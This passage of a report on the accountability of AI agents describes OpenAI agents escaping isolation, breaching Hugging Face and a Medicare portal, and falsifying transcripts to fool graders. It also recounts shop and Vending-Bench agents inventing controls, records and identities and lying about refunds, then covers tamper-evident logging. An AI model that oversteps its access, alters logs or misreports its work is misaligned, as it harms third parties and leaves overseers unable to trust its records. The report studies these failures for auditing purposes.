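They tested completeness with the same method, drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the matching action in the transcripts. From this they estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the missing activity disappeared when an agent's sandbox reset, and an unknown share of the transcripts seem to end early. The copy of the board also doesn't include the files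 that agents exchanged through outside services.

Investigators' findings also depend on which transcripts they receive. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this sample was, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, and the investigators substantially revised their report. Similarly, an operator that searches only for known bad acts will miss commitments that do not contain its search terms.

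The integrity of the transcripts is harder to judge. Many agents believed the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to change them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the record shows a different command from the one that ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model would have used transcripts like the ones they had.

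The board may also have changed before OpenAI copied it. By 19 July, the day before the copy was made, agents had administrator rights over the cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues saw failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and they think serious tampering is unlikely. However, they could not check the transcripts from 19 July. An operator that keeps its only log on a server its agents can reach will have trouble proving that the log is intact, even if the agents never altered it.

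The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credit in six days. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts are probably about right, because they checked the figures in several ways, but their accounts of what particular agents did deserve less confidence.

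### The Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not know that somebody had broken in. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. According to *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age, the agent was researching public spending on medicines and found a way in after the portal refused some of its requests. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

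Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not detect the OpenAI agent's access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed it. OpenAI found the access while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

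TechRadar puts the total delay at 84 days, counting from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days if both dates are Australian. OpenAI knew about the access for about a month before it told anyone in Canberra. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as conceding that it was better "to inform even with partial information".

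The warning was then delayed on the government's side. Documents tabled in parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's email arrived in a mailbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Services Australia's security team found it during a routine sweep at 2.12 pm on Friday and confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Services Australia had the message from the moment it arrived, but nobody noticed it for a day and a half. A supplier's letter about a contract could go unnoticed for just as long in a shared purchasing mailbox.

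Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia "might not have been discovered" as a victim without OpenAI's email. The public account of what the agent did therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's records. Services Australia could confirm that the weakness existed, but that does not show everything the agent did with it.

The official account has changed since September, when Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites as apparently "entirely normal". According to a later timeline in Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. A failed attempt may look like an ordinary refused request in a website's log, so the agent's transcript is more likely to show what it was trying to do.

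### Discovery times compared

The table lists the two intrusions alongside two earlier events inside OpenAI. The intervals come from the dates in OpenAI's report, the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and TechRadar's article.

| Event | What the agents did | Record that revealed it | Who held the record | Time to discovery | Time from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board, from 12 May | Left messages for one another in Artifactory | OpenAI names no specific record; an internal team saw the activity | OpenAI | About 14 days | Incident-response leaders still unaware in early July |
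| Artifactory takeover, 26 June | Gave themselves administrator access | Alert and server evidence after an outage | OpenAI | 9 days | 1 day, to Artifactory's developer |
| Hugging Face breach, from 11 July | Entered production systems and copied private data | Security alerts, later matched with OpenAI's files | Hugging Face, then both companies | 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | Same day, once OpenAI made the link |
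| Medicare portal, 18 June | Read non-public files and wrote a test file | Review of old agent runs | OpenAI | 54 days | 30 days |

Hugging Face found its intruder quickly because it monitored the systems the agents entered. OpenAI had the fuller record of both intrusions, but its transcripts did not help until someone had a reason to read them. Someone read the Hugging Face transcripts after an alert about a different attack, on OpenAI's own servers, and the Medicare transcripts after the scandal over Hugging Face.

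The last column matters for commitments too, since an operator that is slow to object to an unauthorised contract may end up ratifying it.

OpenAI could look back at the Medicare run only because it had kept the data. It has since reviewed billions of agent runs. Information Age reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than US$500,000 a day. A company with one purchasing agent would have much less data to search, but it might also find much less if it had left its tracing software on default settings that omit the text of emails.

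The incidents suggest that an operator with limited time could start with runs in which the agent met a refusal or a missing tool and still reported success. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model has ever solved. The Medicare agent, too, went beyond its permissions after the portal rejected its request. Nobody has tested whether searching such runs would find unrecorded business promises, but it would take little effort.

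### Borrowed credentials and invented names

A log can record an act but attribute it to the wrong person. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. The service's log would normally name the credential's owner rather than the agent, as it would if the agent had worked through an employee's login. The entry would also mislead readers about the agent's authority, because whoever issued the credential had not issued it for that task.

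The Hugging Face agents caused the same problem for strangers. They found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. When an agent used one to create or change something on the site, it acted under the account of someone with no connection to OpenAI. If a purchasing agent accepted a contract this way, the supplier would have good evidence that the wrong customer had agreed to it.

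The case closest to an unrecorded business communication occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a project. The agent was trying to influence somebody's decision, as a purchasing agent does when it negotiates, and not just breaking into a server.

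Invented names would cause trouble for both sides of a commercial deal. An operator that searched its records for messages in its agent's name would miss any sent under a false one. The counterparty would hold a promise from somebody who does not exist, and could hardly rely on apparent authority without first connecting the false name to the operator. The agent's trace, which the operator would hold, might be the only record that makes the connection.

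### How far the incidents apply to business agents

These cases don't show how often such incidents happen. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but that number depends on how much data it has reviewed and what it searched for. Dividing the number by billions of runs would not give a meaningful rate, because one run can affect several organisations and some runs had no intended route to the internet. Incidents that nobody noticed are also missing from the count, and the Medicare access almost went unnoticed.

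The agents were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the ExploitGym tests, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that it did not plan to release. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software of its public products reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These differences make a similar attack by an ordinary purchasing agent less likely, but they have little bearing on whether an agent will accept a twelve-month contract by email, which requires no break-in and may pass every safeguard as normal work. Agents that ran real shops provide more direct evidence on such deals.

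Counterparties also behave differently from victims. Services Australia did not know it had anything to complain about, whereas a supplier that expects $900 a month will send an invoice. The operator should therefore learn of promises to pay fairly soon, even if its own records are poor. A promise to hold a price until March, or to refund a customer if a product fails, costs nothing until somebody relies on it. The counterparty has no reason to mention it before then, so the operator may hear nothing about it from outside for months.

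## Trials in which agents ran shops and made deals

Agents make promises of this kind in ordinary trade, and the clearest evidence comes from small shops. In Project Vend, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let an agent run a vending business in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them businesses to manage. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Staff at both companies read much of what the agents wrote, so they saw offers that an ordinary operator could easily have missed.

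### Project Vend's first phase

The first phase lasted about a month in spring 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its email tool for ordering stock could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent's messages to "suppliers" therefore could not commit anyone outside the trial, but its customers were Anthropic employees who paid real money.

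The agent quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which were popular with the staff, without checking what the cubes cost. It also gave out discount codes and let other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

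The shop took payment through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time the agent told customers to pay an account it had invented. Anyone who tried would have had the shop's written instruction as evidence, but the shop's Venmo history would have contained no record of the attempt.

### An approver built on the same model

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and better tools. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on this phase, describes a customer database that let the agent track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. The agent could now see what each item had cost, set itself reminders, and create payment links to collect money before it ordered anything. It could also browse suppliers' websites, but Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying. That limited what the agent could spend,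 but it could still offer prices, refunds, credit and wages in chat.

Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as "CEO" and ran on the same underlying model. Its rules required CEO approval for all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin below 50%.

Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the CEO agent refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that a discount gives up some or all of the profit on an item, while these refunds and credits gave up all the revenue. The shop did start to make money, perhaps "in spite of the CEO", in Anthropic's words.

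The new CEO agent restrained discounts, which had caused trouble before, but allowed refunds, which were more expensive. This is stronger evidence of bad judgement than the 89% approval rate, since many of the requests may have been reasonable. Anthropic attributes the shift partly to the shared model, which gave the CEO agent many of the same blind spots as the agent it supervised. That explanation is plausible but untested, because Anthropic reports no comparison with a CEO built on a different model and kept changing the prompts and tools throughout.

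Such approvals can look more independent in an operator's records than they were. An entry reading "approved by the CEO agent" would pass the attribution test because it names an approver, and a later reader would naturally assume that the approver had judged the decision independently.

Anthropic got better results by making the agent check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. The agent then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but the shop was more likely to honor them.

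### The onion contract and the job offer

One of the phase-two deals began when an Anthropic engineer asked the agent for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The CEO agent looked up wholesalers, found prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed $0.65, which made a baseline of $260 for 400 pounds.

Under the proposed terms, the engineer would buy all the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the January price and $0.65 in cash. If onions then cost $0.80, the shop would owe 400 × $0.15 = $60. If they cost $1.30, it would owe $260, and the terms set no limit on the amount it could owe. If the price fell below $0.65, the engineer would owe the shop.

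Neither agent saw a problem. The next step was to get exact quotes from suppliers, but another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and the CEO agent cancelled the plan. Sending the contract for approval would not have stopped the deal, because the approver had written the terms itself. Withholding the payment interface would not have stopped it either, because no money was due until January. The deal also involved no purchase order or delivery, the events that usually prompt an entry in a company's records.

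The job offer came about after an employee told the agent that people were taking items without paying. The agent first asked what they had taken, so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of identifying them. It then asked the employee to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating pay, offering $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a second employee pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the job would need CEO approval anyway.

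The agent mentioned the approval rule only after somebody challenged the offer. If the first employee had accepted immediately, the chat would have shown an offer and an acceptance with no condition attached. Whether that would bind Anthropic depends on the law of authority discussed earlier. In both cases, a colleague who happened to be reading the same chat caught the problem.

### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

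Andon Labs ran similar machines at other companies. By August 2025 it had seven, with more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) includes a larger promise than either of the Project Vend deals. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 made it during a "Happy Hour" in which the agent sold everything for $1.

A customer asked to buy credit for later use, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, whom the report calls Ben, asked for 1,000 of these $50 credits. The agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but agreed to $50,000 after Ben corrected the arithmetic. It then let him pay the $1,000 price out of his new credit, along with $13 of other orders. This left him with $48,987, about three and a half times the total sales of all seven machines to that point.

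When someone later questioned the Happy Hour's finances, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert that put the cost of goods at about $493,345 against $40 of revenue. The orders included a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The alert also described Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although the chat showed him paying with credit. It did not mention the $48,987 that the shop apparently still owed him, so a manager who had only the alert would not have known the size of the largest debt. The agent eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

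People stopped two other deals at an earlier stage. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for a customer with a pretend budget of $1 million, but the email failed Andon Labs' human review. Some users created Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to complete every purchase. These human checks covered emails and purchases but not promises made in chat, such as the $50,000 of credit.

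### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

In 2026 Andon Labs gave its agents far more authority. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. PBS's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the Stockholm café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini.

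Andon Labs left some legal steps to people. It signed the lease in both places and formally employs the workers the agents chose. Fortune (2026) reports that it guarantees the pay of the San Francisco staff. If Luna cancels a shift there, people at Andon Labs sort out the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The details of the café's deals come from Daily Sabah and from PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on a post by Andon Labs.

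| Act | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Andon Labs signed | Andon Labs signed |
| Employment | Luna chose the staff; Andon Labs employs them | Mona chose the staff; Andon Labs employs them |
| Permits | Andon Labs obtained them | Mona secured food-handling and outdoor-seating permits |
| Suppliers and services | Luna chose and ordered stock, and hired and paid painters | Mona negotiated supply contracts and set up electricity and internet |
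| Other deals | Luna applied for credit and reported consignment deals with artists | Mona sold prepaid coffee and the name of a pastry |

The last two café deals created commitments that outlasted the payment. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes to give away, each good for a free coffee. A startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. The café took in about $4,659 in its first two weeks. If that figure includes both payments, more than a quarter of it came with continuing obligations. A bank statement would show the $952 but not how many coffees the café still owed.

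Mona's purchases were harder to keep track of. PYMNTS reports that the agent placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona often responded to mistakes by sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. To know what the café owed, a bookkeeper would have had to match each order with any later emails and find out which changes the supplier had accepted. Willison objects on ethical grounds that the suppliers had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and he thinks a person should approve outbound actions that affect others.

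Mona also signed emails with other people's names. It wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department as an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Someone told it to stop, but it did the same thing under a second colleague's name. Mona applied for the outdoor-seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system, and attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back for revision.

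### Agents' own accounts of their dealings

The trials suggest that if an operator finds a gap in its records and asks the agent what it agreed to, the agent could give a detailed, confident answer that is wrong.

During Project Vend's first phase, the agent described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its original contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day, its internal notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. The agent relied on these notes as its memory because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. An invented entry could affect later decisions as easily as a true one, and would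 look the same to an auditor.

Other agents invented controls on their purchases or prices. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. It described a script that logged in to the company's account, filled a cart and stopped at the last page so that a person could approve the payment. No such script existed, but when Backlund repeatedly challenged the agent, it supplied a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. A second agent, on the smaller model gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team and claimed that at least two members reviewed every price change and that the company regularly audited the process. An auditor who accepted either answer would have recorded an approval step that did not exist.

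In another case, the same small model made up a safety inspection report, gave a fake link to it, and claimed to have emailed a copy. In its written reasoning, the model had noted that it could not send email, then added, "But we can say we did." A trace that stored this reasoning would expose the false claim. So would a trace showing no call to an email tool, which is more reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning being candid.

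Andon Labs used monitoring agents to watch for misbehaviour, but they saw only a short window of messages at a time and, the company acknowledges, often could not tell whether a statement was true. The company periodically gave longer histories to a reasoning model for a second check. Even a complete transcript may not settle whether a supplier offered a certain price by phone or a customer paid, so confirming such claims takes a record from the other party.

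The newer shops had milder forms of the same trouble. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna, an AI store manager, told callers it had ordered tea from a vendor, though the shop sells no tea. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) describes how Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy itself, but people had to remind it of the rules before it acted. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own words, Luna mentions the shop's consignment deals with artists and claims to have approved them without asking a person first. The claim may well be true, but the artists' copies of the agreements would be better evidence than Luna's account.

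### Unpaid refunds in simulated businesses

Several news reports claim that Claude promised customers refunds and never paid them. These were simulated customers in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' test in which a model runs an imaginary vending business for a year. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may be adversarial, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Refunds lower the score, but breaking a promise doesn't unless the simulation includes a penalty for it.

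Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the agent agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then backed out. Inc. gives the amount as $3.50 and quotes Andon Labs' summary, which lists "lying to customers about refunds" among the model's tactics. According to Claude World, the agent praised its "Refund Avoidance" in its year-end notes.

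Daily Sabah's report attributes the unpaid refunds to "the AI agent" in general, which is too broad because later models behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive behaviour was largely absent from Claude Opus 4.8, though the model seemed to be avoiding punishment rather than acting on principle. The deception partly returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model falsely telling a supplier that it had a cheaper quote from a rival. It also quotes the model's reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of a simulation.

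Claude Opus 5, tested in July, mostly ignored the customers. Over six runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several models compete, it paid $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, notes that Opus 5, unlike Opus 4.6, made no false promises to pay.

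A broken promise and an ignored complaint leave different records. If the agent promises $3.50 and doesn't pay, an auditor can compare its message with the payment log. If it ignores a complaint, the only evidence is the customer's email, so a search of the agent's messages would miss it.

According to TechFeed, Opus 5 earned its record balance of $11,182 in the test in which each model runs its business alone. TechRepublic implies that the balance came from the conduct described above, but its account is less precise. In the Arena round of 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, and Opus 5 had about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol spent very little on refunds, an average of $109 a run.

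The Arena also tested promises between agents. Opus 5 broke 11 price truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Such price-fixing deals may well be illegal, so nobody should want the agents to keep them. But the broken truces show that a model can agree to terms in one message and disregard them later in the same run, even though the message in which it agreed is still in its mail.

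### How often agents exceed their authority

None of these trials shows what share of an agent's commitments exceeded its authority. An estimate would require a count of all its commitments and a count of those beyond its authority. The roughly 900 requests that reached Project Vend's CEO agent cover only cases in which the first agent asked, so they would not have included the security job.

The customers probably pushed the number up. Andon Labs reports that people tried to trick its agents several times a day at most locations. Anthropic invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to do the same, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that they talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. Few suppliers would spend an afternoon trying to talk a purchasing agent into a deal like selling them a Cybertruck for $1. But a supplier with money at stake has more reason to hold an agent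 to a bad bargain than the employees did, who were having fun with the office fridge and let the agents cancel.

Observers are more likely to find strange commitments in a closely watched trial than in a normal business, but they also interrupt them. Nobody learned whether the onion contract would have reached the customer database, or whether anyone would have noticed the debt in January. The sums were also small, so the trials provide little evidence of how agents behave when an order is worth $100,000 and the other side has lawyers.

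Fortune reports that Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent, rejected a forged letter of authorisation. A similar trick, using copied Slack profiles, had fooled an earlier agent. But reliability both improved and worsened across the models from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, which is a reason not to assume that each new model will be more reliable than the last.

The shop and the café dealt with more realistic counterparties, since their suppliers were ordinary businesses. But Andon Labs gave the agents such broad authority that few purchases could exceed it. Mona's purchase of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove was a poor decision, but it was within the agent's authority. To measure breaches of a spending limit like the one in the $10,800 example, a trial would need a written limit and a full list of the agent's promises, including any that suppliers had not yet mentioned.

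## What a log can and cannot prove

An operator can use decades-old techniques that need little computing power to make it easy to detect changes to its agent's log. These techniques do little to show that the log contains every commitment the agent made, which is much harder to prove.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who holds the hash of an email can check later whether a given text is the original, but can't read the email from the hash.

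A signer computes a digital signature from the data and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. The signature doesn't prove that the data are true. If the private key is on the server where the agent runs, whoever controls that server can sign too.

A hash chain links the entries of a log. If r(i) is the text of entry i and h(i) is its stored hash, then

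h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

where H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each hash covers the one before it, so h(5) depends on all five entries. The table shows a chain for the purchasing agent in the $10,800 example, with invented hashes of four characters. For the last column, someone has changed "twelve months" in entry 3 to "one month", and a checker has recomputed every hash from the start.

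| Entry | Record | Stored hash | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier offers service at $900 a month | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | $900 is within the $5,000 limit | e402 | e402 |
| 3 | Email sent: "we accept for twelve months" | 91d4 | 0b7a |
| 4 | Supplier confirms the start date | 5f38 | c6e1 |
| 5 | Task closed | a90d | 32f7 |

The mismatch starts at entry 3, so the checker knows where to look. But the check works only if the person who changed the entry left the stored hashes alone. Anyone can compute the hashes without a secret, so that person could also replace the last three with the new values, and the altered log would pass.

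Deleting entries 4 and 5 is even easier, because the first three entries are a valid chain on their own. The company can guard against both tricks by sending the number of entries and the latest hash ("5, a90d") to an outsider, such as its auditor, at the end of each day. The auditor learns nothing about the contract from this, but would notice if the company later produced a log of three entries, or one of five entries ending in 32f7.

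Now suppose the agent accepted the contract in a chat that nobody logged. The log has four entries, the company hashes them correctly, and the auditor receives the right count and latest hash. Every check passes even though the acceptance is missing from the log.

### Why integrity does not imply completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this gap is general. The proof assumes that the audited party writes and signs its own log, and that it may leave actions out but never invents any. For example, an agent might send two emails in March, both approved by a person. Or it might also send a third without approval and omit it from the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. The claim "a person approved every email" is true in the first case and false in the second, so the only safe verdict is that the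 log cannot settle it. Signatures, hash chains and hashes lodged with outsiders don't change this, because an act that never enters the log affects none of them.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence, just one email that certainly went out and a complete record of approvals that doesn't include it.

Zhao also works through a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor knows about the fourth email only because the gateway kept a separate record, and can't yet tell who sent it. Financial auditors distinguish "occurrence", which means that the recorded events happened, from "completeness",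 which means that every event was recorded.

### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every later entry, which is slow for a long log and exposes unrelated entries. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. With four entries A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs to get H(AB) and H(CD), then hashes those two together to get a single root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, H(D) and H(AB). The auditor hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get H(CD), combines that with H(AB), and checks that the final hash matches the root.

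The number of hashes needed to prove that an entry belongs to a log grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. According to *Right to History*, a log of 10,000 entries requires 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A similar proof shows that the current log begins with an exact copy of an older version, so the operator has only added entries since then.

The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested. The logs are close to complete because some major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. Business promises have no equivalent check, because a supplier will accept "happy to go ahead on those terms" without asking for proof that the sender has logged it.

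Ordinary agent software now includes Merkle trees. Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* shows developers how to build one and how an outsider can check an entry against a published root. But an entry exists only if the developer's code calls the logging function, so the check covers only what the developer chose to log. The tutorial's log files are also signed with HMAC, which uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so an outsider who had the key to check a file could also forge it.

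### What an outside witness adds

An operator could keep two logs and show one to its supplier and the other to its auditor. Each log would be valid on its own, so the supplier and auditor would discover the deception only by comparing roots. An individual's draft on the website of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, gives this job to a "witness" who is independent of the log's keeper. The witness checks that each new root is consistent with the previous one, countersigns it, and publishes the countersignature where the keeper can't remove it.

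Halo-record, a free Python package by Brian Kuan, runs inside the agent's own software and adds a record to a hash chain for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. The project's page, *halo-record*, warns that an operator who holds the only copy can delete the records of a bad day and recompute the hashes. To guard against this, anyone can act as a witness, who receives only the number of records and the latest hash.

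The page calls the result of this check a "completeness verdict", which is too strong. A witness that received a hash on Tuesday night can detect the later deletion of Tuesday's records, but not the absence of a record that the operator never wrote. The page mentions this possibility, and Zhao's proof covers it.

In *Show HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a reader suggested another way to find omissions. The vendor should commit in advance to a list of what it will deliver, so that anything missing shows up as a gap. Kuan, writing as brian_kuan, replied that this catches declared work that never arrives but not "the thing nobody put on the list". A contract that an agent accepted on its own initiative would not be on any list.

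Few people use Halo-record so far. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan describes the adopters as mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He also agreed with a Hacker News reader that no well-known organisation hosts a witness. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a witness himself, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the need for one. But a log that only its owner holds has the same weakness regardless of his motive.

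### When the operator wants to rewrite the log

The company could avoid an $8,100 claim over the $10,800 contract if entry 3 disappeared, and it controls the server, the recorder and the signing key. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system designed for cases where the operator has this kind of motive. The system groups entries into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and publishes a hash of the root on a public blockchain. Each published hash also covers the one before it, so an operator can't drop a whole batch unnoticed.

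The batch size determines how long the operator has to rewrite an entry. At one entry a second and 100 entries a batch, the operator has at most about 100 seconds before the hash becomes public. It could also delay publication, so somebody has to watch for late hashes. If the operator loses or destroys the entries, the blockchain shows only that a log once existed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile only when the two sides haven't agreed on a neutral outsider beforehand. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough, and if the parties have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. Most companies that buy from each other regularly could name such an outsider in their contract, so they probably wouldn't need a blockchain.

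The company that provides the model may also have a useful copy of the model calls, which the operator can't edit. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls and found them identical to their own record. If a purchasing agent's model wrote "we accept for twelve months", the provider's copy would include those words, but it wouldn't prove that the email was sent.

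None of these copies protects against an entry that was false when the operator wrote it. *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of agents, concludes that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder from inside the organisation that controls it (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026). An investigator can at most find where its log conflicts with another organisation's.

### The condition for completeness

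A log of an agent's acts is complete only if every route by which the agent can affect the outside world passes through a recorder. The recorder must also write an entry for each act and keep it. If the agent has a web browser, a recorder that covers only the email and payment systems can miss acts carried out through the browser.

Sardianos and colleagues put recorders outside the agents at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries. If the entries run 41, 42, 44, an auditor can tell that one is missing but not what it contained. However, an action taken through an unrecorded channel gets no number, so it leaves no gap. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to publish a signed list of its recorded channels and its known unrecorded ones before the agent starts work. A court could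 then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence the operator never committed to keeping.

"Completeness" often has a narrower meaning in this literature. In *Right to History*, it means that the log contains every action that is submitted to the recording software and passes a permission check and a budget check. Refused actions leave no entry. The agent runs commands itself and then reports the results, and the software checks the format of each report but not whether it is true. A log could meet this definition and still lack a contract that the agent accepted in a browser and never reported.

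Closing the other routes is mostly a matter of network design. Dai and colleagues ran agents on an isolated network whose only exit was a logging server, and no other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. But the agents were doing coding tasks that took at most seven minutes. OpenAI also intended to isolate its ExploitGym agents, but they found a way out through its package store. An operator should therefore test whether any other route exists, and repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool.

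An honest recorder can also lose entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) asks whether a log stays complete under heavy load, and notes that other researchers ask instead how to make logs immutable.

### Why the agent should not keep its own record

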